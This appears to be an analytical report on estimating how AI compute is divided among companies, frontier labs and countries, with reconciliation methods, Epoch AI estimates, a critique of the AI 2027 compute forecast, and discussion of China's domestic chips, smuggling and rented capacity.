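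Minimum-trace reconciliation can also miss useful information inside a single forecast. Nguyen and colleagues simulated two parts that depend on a hidden common factor, and gave only one part's forecaster advance knowledge of that factor. The mean squared errors summed to 7.8 for the base forecasts and 4.3 after minimum-trace reconciliation. The best possible sum was 4.0, and their own method came within simulation error of it. Their method predicts each series from all the past forecasts, not just from the gaps between them, but it has more coefficients to estimate, so it needs even more history.

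### What AI compute lacks

These methods need a record of forecasts and outcomes, but AI compute has only a few years of estimates, which researchers still revise. A world total with six parts involves seven series, so *W* has 28 different entries to estimate. Three years of errors can't produce a usable matrix, because a sample covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer observations than series. The robust method doesn't solve this, because its range for *W* comes from the same history.

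The set of actors also changes. Oracle's rapid AI expansion began around 2024, and xAI has become part of SpaceX. Each entry or merger changes *S*, and a new actor has no past forecast errors.

Forecasters usually calculate "Other" as the total minus the named actors. The forecasts then always add up, even if they are wrong, because raising the estimate for Microsoft lowers "Other" by the same amount. Comparing the parts with the total can reveal errors only if the forecaster estimates "Other" separately. For Nvidia's chips, the evidence for such an estimate is only partial. Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of the compute Nvidia has sold belongs to owners for whom it has no full breakdown, many of them smaller AI cloud companies. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", which roughly means national projects outside the United States. These projects probably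 belong mostly in "Other", so their share suggests a rough minimum for it, though "sovereign AI" has no clear definition.

One compromise is to use the formula with uncertainties estimated by judgment. If errors are roughly normal, dividing the width of a 90% interval by 3.3 gives the standard deviation, and squaring that gives the variance. The interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, implies a standard deviation of about 0.29 million. The forecaster still has to guess how strongly the companies' errors are correlated, but the guess is explicit, so others can change it.

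### Reconciling Nvidia's customers by judgement

When Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among the five hyperscalers, it looks for shares that fit Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates for each company and the companies' capital spending. It reconciles these sources by judgement, without a formula for weighting them.

Nvidia's statements about its revenue cover different groups of customers. For most of 2025, it said that "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that its top five customers, which also include Meta, accounted for slightly over half. Although both figures are close to half, together they imply that the first four companies' share fell, since Meta alone accounted for more than a tenth.

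Analysts' estimates need a conversion too. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes products such as gaming chips that hyperscalers presumably don't buy. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was 19/0.88, or about 21%. The research firm Omdia estimated chip purchases instead, at 485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta, and scaling its figures to a plausible combined share gives similar results. Epoch AI averages the two sources for 2024 and then adjusts each company for 2025:

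- Microsoft stays at 21%, because its capital spending suggests a stable share.
- Meta rises from 11% to about 13%. At 11%, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025, which is hard to believe when AI was driving the growth in that spending.
- Amazon gains a percentage point and Google loses one, because Bloomberg's latest estimate put Amazon ahead. Both then gain about two points, because the analysts' shares for the cloud companies were too low to match Nvidia's statements.
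- Oracle goes from roughly 5% to 7–8%. Its capital spending was about half of Meta's, which would imply about 6%, but Oracle leases its buildings and so spends more of its budget on computing equipment.

For the last quarter, Epoch AI lowers all five shares until they sum to 53%. The final column below shows the result if the reduction is proportional and Oracle starts at 7.5%.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Scaled to 53% |
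|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | 18.7% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | 11.6% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | 8.0% |
| Google | 8% | 9% | 8.0% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% | 6.7% |

Applying the stated adjustments to a starting share of 8% each would put Amazon at 11% and Google at 9%, but Epoch AI's summary of the year gives about 9% for both. The lower final quarter explains part of the difference. A difference of a percentage point or two is within the uncertainty of these figures.

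The last step turns shares of revenue into shares of chips. Hyperscalers reportedly pay 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies, so they get more chips per dollar. If they account for a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, their share of revenue understates their share of chips by a factor of

*(1 − hd) / (1 − d)*

If *h* is one half, this is 1.03 to 1.06, so half of the revenue buys 51–53% of the chips. Epoch AI applies the result only to chips not designed for the Chinese market.

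This process resembles minimum-trace reconciliation done by hand. Epoch AI treats Nvidia's statements as nearly exact, keeps Microsoft's well-documented share unchanged and makes larger changes where the evidence is weaker. Requiring the shares to fit together also rules out some values. An Amazon share of 15%, for instance, would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta to match their capital spending.

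Nobody can check the weights, because they are never written down. The evidence also conflicts in places. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta, both lower than the shares it chose. Evidence that played no part in setting the shares supports them better. Oracle's share implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. Its largest site, Stargate Abilene, had about 250,000 by September, and half of the total is a believable fraction for that site.

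Epoch AI makes bottom-up estimates for Nvidia's other large customers, and errors in these can end up in "Other". For xAI, it mostly counts chips already running in xAI's data centres, so chips that xAI has bought but not installed are counted as someone else's. For CoreWeave, it adds an estimate of chips awaiting installation, which raises CoreWeave's total from 781,000 to 852,000 H100e.

### Fitting a table of owners and users

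A table with owners as rows and users as columns has to match both the owners' totals and the users' totals. Iterative proportional fitting is a standard way to fill it in. The forecaster starts with a rough guess for each cell, scales every row to match its owner's total, then scales every column to match its user's total. Scaling the columns changes the row totals, so the forecaster repeats both steps until the changes become negligible.

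Suppose cloud companies X and Y own 60 and 40 units of compute, and labs P and Q each use 50. Reported contracts suggest the amounts in the first row below, but they cover only 70 of the 100 units.

| Step | X to P | X to Q | Y to P | Y to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Scale rows to 60 and 40 | 45 | 15 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Scale columns to 50 and 50 | 38.6 | 18 | 11.4 | 32 |
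| Scale rows again | 40.9 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 29.5 |
| Final result | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The method changes the entries but preserves the ratio (X to P × Y to Q) / (X to Q × Y to P) from the starting guess. This ratio is 30 × 20 / (10 × 10) = 6 at the start and 40 × 30 / (20 × 10) = 6 at the end. The final table therefore keeps the pattern in the contracts, in which P relies mainly on X and Q mainly on Y.

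With no information about contracts, the forecaster might start with equal numbers in every cell. The result would be 30, 30, 20 and 20, which matches the totals just as well, so the forecaster can't tell from the totals alone who rents from whom. In a two-by-two table, one reliable contract is enough to fix every cell, because the other three follow by subtraction. A table with five named owners, five named users and an "Other" on each side has 36 cells, and 25 of them could still vary freely even with all the totals known. Most of the detail in such a table would come from the starting guess.

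A zero in the starting guess stays zero, which is useful when the forecaster knows that a lab rents nothing from a company. But too many zeros can make the totals impossible to match. If X rented nothing to Q in the example, P would have to use all 60 of X's units, although it uses only 50 in total. The scaling would then never settle, which is a sign that the zero or one of the totals is wrong. The scaling also never settles if the owners' totals include chips that are not yet installed and the users' totals don't.

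## Dividing compute among companies

A table of who owns and who uses AI compute needs a total for each owner and each user. Five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five frontier labs probably used between 38% and 47% of the compute then in operation, but two of them belong to Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their chips. Dean's AI 2027 forecast was close for the leading lab in 2025 and far too high for xAI.

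### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google had the most, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs.

Google's fleet grew 3.7-fold in 2025, from 1.36 million H100e, which raised its share of all chips sold from about 20% to 25%. Meta's fleet grew 2.8-fold, to 2.3 million H100e, but its share fell by about one percentage point.

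The estimates also differ slightly between editions. In a newsletter, Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Combining the early share from the newsletter with the later share from the newer edition gives a rise of 11 points, whereas each edition on its own shows a rise of 6 to 8.

Assuming that these five owners would keep their early-2024 share would have predicted their combined compute fairly well. The forecast would have been 12.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 11% below their estimated 14.2 million. The same method was off by 34% for OpenAI's compute over a single year.

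Because the world had so little AI compute in early 2024, the five companies must have bought about 72% of everything added since then. That is almost the same as their share of existing compute, so their share will rise further only if they start buying a larger part of new chips. The latest evidence suggests they are buying a smaller part. Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and Anthropic has begun to buy Google's TPUs, so forecasters can no longer safely count every TPU as Google's. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPU v7 chips from Broadcom, which plans to supply it with 1 gigawatt of them in 2026. That is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

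### Who owns the rest

Of the other 29%, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, CoreWeave about 4% and xAI about 3%. That leaves about 17%, or 3.4 million H100e, for "Other". This includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025. Epoch AI thinks smaller AI cloud companies may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips.

This is hard to reconcile with a third-party estimate, cited by CoreWeave, that CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e, so those 15 would account for less than a quarter of the residual. The rest would have to belong to still smaller firms, AI clouds in Asia, national projects and buyers of chips smuggled into China. Alternatively, the estimate of the residual may be too high. If the five hyperscalers owned 75% instead of 71%, "Other" would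 shrink by nearly a quarter.

Ownership can also be less clear than a list suggests. For example, Epoch AI credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Some chips are also rented twice. Microsoft, which almost certainly provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, rents some compute from smaller clouds and then rents it to its own customers. If Microsoft rents CoreWeave's chips to OpenAI, they belong under CoreWeave in the list of owners and under OpenAI in the list of users, and Microsoft appears in neither list for those chips.

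### Users

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference.

| Lab | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
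| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians sum to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of all chips sold, 38% of those in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 51% if it takes two. The labs' figures count only running chips, so 31% is too low an estimate of their share.

The 51% is too high because a two-quarter delay would reduce the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab as well as the world total. Epoch AI starts both estimates from the chips the labs' parent companies have bought, then subtracts those still awaiting installation. With the delay, Google DeepMind would have about 1.26 million H100e and Meta's lab about 0.84 million. The five labs together would have 5.6 million, or 47% of the compute in operation.

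The sum is also uncertain because each lab's figure is uncertain. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the sum is about 5.0 to 7.3 million. The error in Google DeepMind's figure accounts for nearly half of the variance, and the error in the figure for Meta's lab accounts for another fifth. The interval should probably be wider, because the labs' estimates share some errors, such as any error in Nvidia's total sales.

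SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its parent company has disclosed much of what its two main sites contain. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, together equal to 554,000 H100e. Smaller sites and rented chips add perhaps 60,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was running by the end of the year.

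Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, drew around half of that power, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs, at about 980 per megawatt, drew the rest. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e. The estimate depends more on the power figure, which is a competitor's guess. Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi offer some support for the estimate, since they probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e before counting anything it rented elsewhere.

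### Labs inside larger companies

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the hardest step is dividing the parent company's fleet among its own uses. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, so Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute as

*D = F × [c × a + (1 − c) × b]*

where *F* is Google's running fleet, *c* is the part assigned to Google Cloud, *a* is DeepMind's share of the Cloud part and *b* is its share of everything else. With medians of 3.42 million H100e for *F*, 50% for *c*, 35% for *a* and 57% for *b*, DeepMind has 46% of the fleet, or 1.58 million. Here DeepMind's compute includes the chips that serve its Gemini models to Google's customers.

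Only *c* comes from Google. For *a*, Epoch AI doubts that serving Gemini to business customers took more than a million H100e, because Google appears to sell less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI. The evidence for *b* is mostly financial. Alphabet spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google pays much less than OpenAI per chip-hour. This suggests that DeepMind's research alone used something like a million H100e.

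SemiAnalysis puts DeepMind's training higher, at about 40% of all Google's compute. If half goes to Cloud, that would leave only 10% for consumer versions of Gemini and the AI in search, advertising and every other Google product. Epoch AI notes the conflict and uses a wide range for DeepMind's total, from 32% to 67% of Google's compute.

Meta has disclosed even less. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. But capital spending also pays for things unrelated to AI, so the core business may not have received most of the AI chips. If 70% of the spending was for AI, and the core business took 51% of the total, including everything unrelated to AI, recommendation systems could have received as little as 30% of the AI spending. Some analysts estimate that these systems used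 50–60% of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates the share for Meta's AI lab at 33% to 80%, a range it calls rough.

Better data on chip purchases would not be enough to determine these shares. Google and Meta can move chips from advertising to model training without buying new ones, and some work, such as research that improves both, does not clearly belong in either category.

### Models served through a partner's cloud

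Cloud companies also sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which they run on their own chips. Epoch AI uses the developers' accounting to decide whose compute this is. Anthropic records all the revenue from these sales and pays for the chips, so Epoch AI counts the chips as Anthropic's compute. OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and didn't pay for the chips, so Epoch AI doesn't count them as OpenAI's. OpenAI stopped receiving that share after a renegotiation in April 2026.

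To estimate how much of Anthropic's compute went to sales through cloud providers, Epoch AI starts with the providers' share of the revenue, which was $360 million in 2025. If the providers kept 20–40% of each sale, total sales through them were $0.9–1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses about $1 billion, near the bottom of that range, and concludes that these sales took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, because research and training used more than half. For OpenAI, it now treats its earlier figure of 25% as a high estimate.

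Using a different accounting method for each company makes Anthropic's compute look larger relative to OpenAI's than using either method for both. Excluding partner-served models for both companies would lower Anthropic's compute from 68% of OpenAI's to about 61%, and including them for both could lower it to 55%.

The better treatment depends on the forecast. A developer can't move a partner's chips to research, so a forecast of the largest model it could train should leave them out. A forecast of how much people use its models should include those chips. The choice is becoming more important. In early 2026, OpenAI claimed that Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion would be $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting rules, which suggests that more than a quarter of Anthropic's sales were going through cloud providers.

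### How AI 2027 divided compute

For 2025, Dean started from the companies' spending plans. Microsoft had announced $80 billion, and he expected 70% of it to go to AI servers, up from 55% the year before. That $56 billion would buy 2.4 million H100e at $23,000 each. He forecast gains of 2.2 million each for Amazon and Google, 1.6 million for Meta and 1.3 million for xAI.

These gains sum to 9.7 million H100e, but he expected the whole world's stock to grow by only 9.5 million. Everyone else, including Oracle, CoreWeave and all of China, would together have ended the year with less compute than they started with. The budgets and the forecast of chip supply were each reasonable but inconsistent with each other.

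Dean underestimated Google, but his worst forecast was for xAI, whose running compute grew by only about 390,000 H100e. Including Colossus 2's second phase, which opened by April 2026, would bring the gain to about 670,000, roughly half of what he forecast. Dean had relied on xAI's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers.

He set the shares for the end of 2027 by judgement. He expected Microsoft to expand quickly to serve OpenAI, Google to grow more slowly because it already had so much compute, and Meta to lose ground because its mostly open models would earn less. The list of users treats OpenAI as the leading company and separates work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most human intellectual work) from other uses.

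| Owner | Share in 2027 | User | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18% | OpenAI | 20% |
| Google | 18% | Google, AGI work | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | Anthropic | 11% |
| Meta | 9% | Meta, AGI work | 6% |
| xAI | 9% | xAI | 12% |
| Leading AI company | 6% | China, AGI work | 12% |
| China's four largest | 8% | Rest of the US | 11% |
| Rest of the US | 9% | Rest of the world | 11% |
| Rest of the world | 5% | | |

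The owners' shares sum to exactly 100%. The users' shares sum to 99%, but the table leaves out other work at Google, Meta and Chinese companies. Going by Dean's figures, that work would add another 4–5%, bringing the total to about 104%.

Most of the excess comes from xAI, which is listed as owning 9% of the world's compute and using 12%. Dean writes that xAI uses exactly the compute it owns, so the two numbers should match. Using 9% in both lists brings the users' total to about 101%, which is close enough to 100% for rounded figures. Meta's entry has a similar slip. It is listed as owning 9%, but Dean also expects it to own 7.5 million of the world's 100 million H100e, which is 7.5%.

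Dean put the leading company's share of the world total in late 2025 at 9%. Multiplied by his world total, that gives 1.6 million H100e, 7% below the later estimate for OpenAI. The 9% share was slightly higher than OpenAI's 8.7% of chips sold and his world total was too low, so the errors partly cancelled.

The same comparison for all five labs uses Epoch AI's median estimates, again as shares of chips sold.

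| Lab | Dean, end of 2024 | Epoch AI, end of 2024 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Dean, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 11% |
| Meta's lab | 4% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 12% |
| All five | 21% | 22% | 31% | 65% |

Dean's starting shares were good. His figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, 360,000 H100e, was above Epoch AI's later interval of 145,000 to 298,000, but his world total for that date was also higher, so Anthropic's share was about right.

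The labs are gaining share as he expected, but more slowly than his 2027 figures require. The ratio of their compute to everyone else's rose by a factor of about 1.6 in 2025. For their share to reach 65%, that ratio would have to double in 2026 and again in 2027. Meta's lab is already close to the share he forecast for 2027, while xAI's share hardly changed.

Google's 16% also looks hard to reach because Dean assumed that AGI work would take 90% of Google's compute by 2027, up from 30% in 2024. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to Cloud in 2026. If that share holds in 2027, DeepMind's models would have to use all of Google's other compute and about 80% of Cloud's to reach 90%. Epoch AI estimates their share of Cloud's compute at 35%. To make up the difference, Google would have to stop renting out most of the chips it rents to outside customers, including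 Anthropic.

### Plans for 2026 and 2027

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple, because chips are also getting cheaper for a given speed. Growth of three to four times would give OpenAI 5.2 to 7.0 million H100e at the end of 2026, or 10–14% of the roughly 50 million that the sales and spending trends imply for the world. For the year from April 2026, Dean forecast that OpenAI would have 14% of a world total of 38 million, or 5.3 million. As in 2025, his forecast of OpenAI's share may be somewhat high and his world total too low.

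Anthropic is growing at least as fast. It reportedly planned to spend $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Besides buying TPUs, it has an agreement with Amazon that aims to bring 1 gigawatt of Trainium chips into service during 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that it has also agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips. The largest figure in circulation is in the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Converting that sum into capacity on a given date requires knowing when each contract starts and how long it runs.

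In August 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*), though he had said in an earlier interview on the podcast that Anthropic would find it very hard to get that far. He also estimated that the two companies were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40–50% in 2027. His figures count the compute that runs Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud as Anthropic's.

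Patel's estimate of the two labs' share for 2026 is consistent with his gigawatt figures. He suggested that the world might add 30 gigawatts that year, and 30% of that is 9. The labs together had about 3.5 gigawatts at the start of the year, so they would end it with an average of a little over 6 each, which fits "more than 5". For 2027 he suggested additions of 50 gigawatts, so a share of 40–50% would bring their total to between 30 and 38 gigawatts. But OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027, as Epoch AI reported in May, was in the "low double digits". If that means 12 gigawatts, Anthropic would need about 20 or more. Either OpenAI has since raised its plans, Anthropic is about to become much larger than OpenAI, or Patel's share for 2027 is too high.

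His forecast also depends on the labs outbidding everyone else for compute. He put its cost at $10–15 million per megawatt and said Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. He expected that advantage to shrink if safety concerns or regulation kept the labs from releasing their best models.

Other companies' plans will widen the gap between the compute each company owns and the compute it uses. In mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two main sites, but a lease to Anthropic left only about 1.1 million for its own lab. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX was due to start renting another 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, in October to Google, which owns more compute than any other company. Dean's assumption that xAI would use all the compute it owned has therefore already proved wrong.

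Meta is moving in the same direction as Google. Its publicly reported rental deals from 2025 come to $7–8 billion a year once they are fully running. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes, that would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, compared with the roughly 90,000 that Meta was renting at the end of 2025. A forecast of its lab's compute based only on the chips Meta buys would omit all of this rented compute.

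## Dividing compute among countries

A country's share of AI compute can mean the chips inside its borders, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use. The definition matters little for the United States, which has 72–78% in most recent estimates. Estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones, and use domestic ones that do less work per watt. National shares also change quickly. The United States received 60–63% of the world's new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, but 78% in the first half of 2026.

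### Location, ownership and use

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has three large data centres whose tenants are probably Chinese. Two belong to DayOne, a Singapore company, and one to Bridge Data Centres. According to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a single short-video company, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. The chips are in Malaysia and a Chinese company probably uses them, but a table of owners lists them under whichever firm bought them. Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam probably counts as Indonesian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

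The Johor and Batam sites added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026, by ChinaTalk's count from Epoch AI's data. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for US licences to ship 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the Commerce Department returned the applications without action. Approval would have raised China's share of compute measured by ownership or use, but not by location.

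### Measuring national shares

Pilz and colleagues added up the performance of known AI supercomputers by country. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so these shares are accurate only if coverage is similar in every country. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses cluster data from Epoch AI, warns that the Chinese figures are a lower bound because they include only verified systems. This is true of China's capacity, but its share could be lower than the data show, because the data miss most American capacity too.

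Epoch AI released a different estimate in October 2026, based on customs records. It adds China's domestic production, since those chips never cross a border. The method relies on companies packaging nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of the supply ships from there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). It estimates that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China received 18% of the chips by number, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, so its average chip had about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

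Customs records also have gaps. Most countries report trade under six-digit product codes that mix AI hardware with other goods, as the Federal Reserve explains, so researchers must estimate how much of each category is AI chips. The importing country may also re-export the goods. Hong Kong, a re-export hub, imported more processors than any other economy in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. Counting its imports without subtracting re-exports would credit it with chips that ended up elsewhere.

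Based on chip sales by customer, the five US hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese customers owned just over 5%. The yearly customs shares imply that only about 68% of the compute sold by then had gone to the United States. If both figures are right, US companies kept at least 2 million H100e abroad, though errors in either count could explain part of the difference.

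China's share of AI compute is more than twice as large measured in electrical power as in H100e. The compute forecast for Europe 2031, a scenario about AI and Europe's future, uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put the share at 11.5% in gigawatts and about 5% in H100e. These figures imply that China gets about 40% as much compute from a gigawatt as the rest of the world does. The gigawatt figures are calculated from chip counts rather than measured electricity use.

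| Definition | Date | United States | China | Europe | Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known supercomputers | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | – | – |
| Destination of compute supplied since 2022 | June 2026 | 72% | about 10% | – | – |
| Destination of new compute | January–June 2026 | 78% | – | – | – |
| Ownership, in H100e | End of 2025 | at least 78% | just over 5% | – | – |
| Power capacity | 2026 | – | 11.5% | about 5% | – |
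| Use, in H100e | Late 2026 | – | 9–12% | – | – |
| Power capacity, forecast | 2031 | just under 70% | 15% | just above 5% | about 2% |

The Gulf figure is the least certain. It assumes that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia build all 8.5 gigawatts of the large projects that Europe 2031 lists, out of a world total of about 370 gigawatts. The range for Chinese use comes from dividing two estimates of China's compute, 4.6 million and about 6 million H100e, by a world total of roughly 50 million at the end of 2026.

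### China's domestic chips

Huawei, China's most important AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If Nvidia supplies two thirds of the roughly 30 million H100e that the world adds that year, Huawei will produce fewer than 800,000.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these differences mean Huawei's compute output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's unless Huawei obtains foreign memory. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

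Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia shows how these chips perform in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. Researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, as they do for American sites. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Three of them are running. Epoch AI reduces the capacity to match a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the area. If the racks were full, the running buildings would have about a third more compute. The campus's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators roughly support the cooling estimate.

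Epoch AI estimates that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The site gets about 480 H100e per megawatt, about 40% of the roughly 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200. The whole campus has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest US site.

Horinger is also growing slowly by world standards. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, about 75% more than in August 2026, while the world total will probably more than double in 2027 alone. A larger addition may come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, though neither company has confirmed the plan. At the 8-bit speed given in Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, the chips would equal about 81,000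 H100e, as much as Horinger has now.

### Legal imports and smuggling

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, but a forecaster can't assume that every H20 is there. In one quarter of 2025, the company sold none in China and about $650 million worth to customers elsewhere, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

The US government later allowed sales of the much faster H200. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies requested licences to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868. But the records list many approved orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips. A forecast that counted approvals as deliveries would include nearly 900,000 H100e that China may not have.

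Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. The ownership data leave these chips out. Adding the median would raise China's share at the end of 2025 from just over 5% to about 9%, close to the customs estimate.

Trade statistics provide some evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $25,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000 H100e, a fifth of the median estimate of smuggled compute. The true number is probably lower, since the price of a server includes parts other than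 the AI chips. Most of the smuggling estimate therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as indictments and news reports.

### Rented capacity and the Chinese total

Epoch AI notes that the smuggling estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, so it excludes chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. They make up a larger share, a third, of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models, because they tend to be in larger clusters. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100e. If nearly all rented chips are in these larger clusters, China's total compute is about 6 million H100e.

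The think tank IFP puts the total at 4.6 million, including 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The two estimates match on the rented fraction and differ mostly on the chips inside China.

| Type of compute | Customs count | Count by owner | Count by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed imports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
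| Smuggled chips | Only if declared | No | Yes |
| Chips rented abroad | No | No | Yes |

Estimates of China's total also depend heavily on the model. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at 2.8 million H100e by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rentals. The estimate rose to about 6 million by November, partly because China's compute grew and partly because ChinaTalk had built a new model.

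A second ChinaTalk analysis reached the same 2.8 million by estimating demand, but it offers weak support for the first because the match could easily be luck. ChinaTalk calculated that China needed at least about 558,000 H100e to train and run its models, then assumed that only 20% of its chips were working at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million. ChinaTalk considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

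### What the regional forecasts assume

AI 2027 keeps China's share of the world's AI compute nearly constant. China has about 12% in mid-2026, and Dean's list of users gives Chinese AGI work 12% at the end of 2027. Dean counted domestic chips, smuggled chips and legal purchases, according to a comment in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*. According to the same comment, US companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones, and Huawei's latest system was about half as cost-efficient as American hardware. At those ratios, US companies would add 8–10 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and China would account for 9–11% of what the two countries add. Its share could then stay close to 12%, as long as export controls became neither stricter nor looser.

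The late-2026 estimates of 9–12% are close to Dean's figure, but they include chips rented abroad. Without those, China would have about 7–10%.

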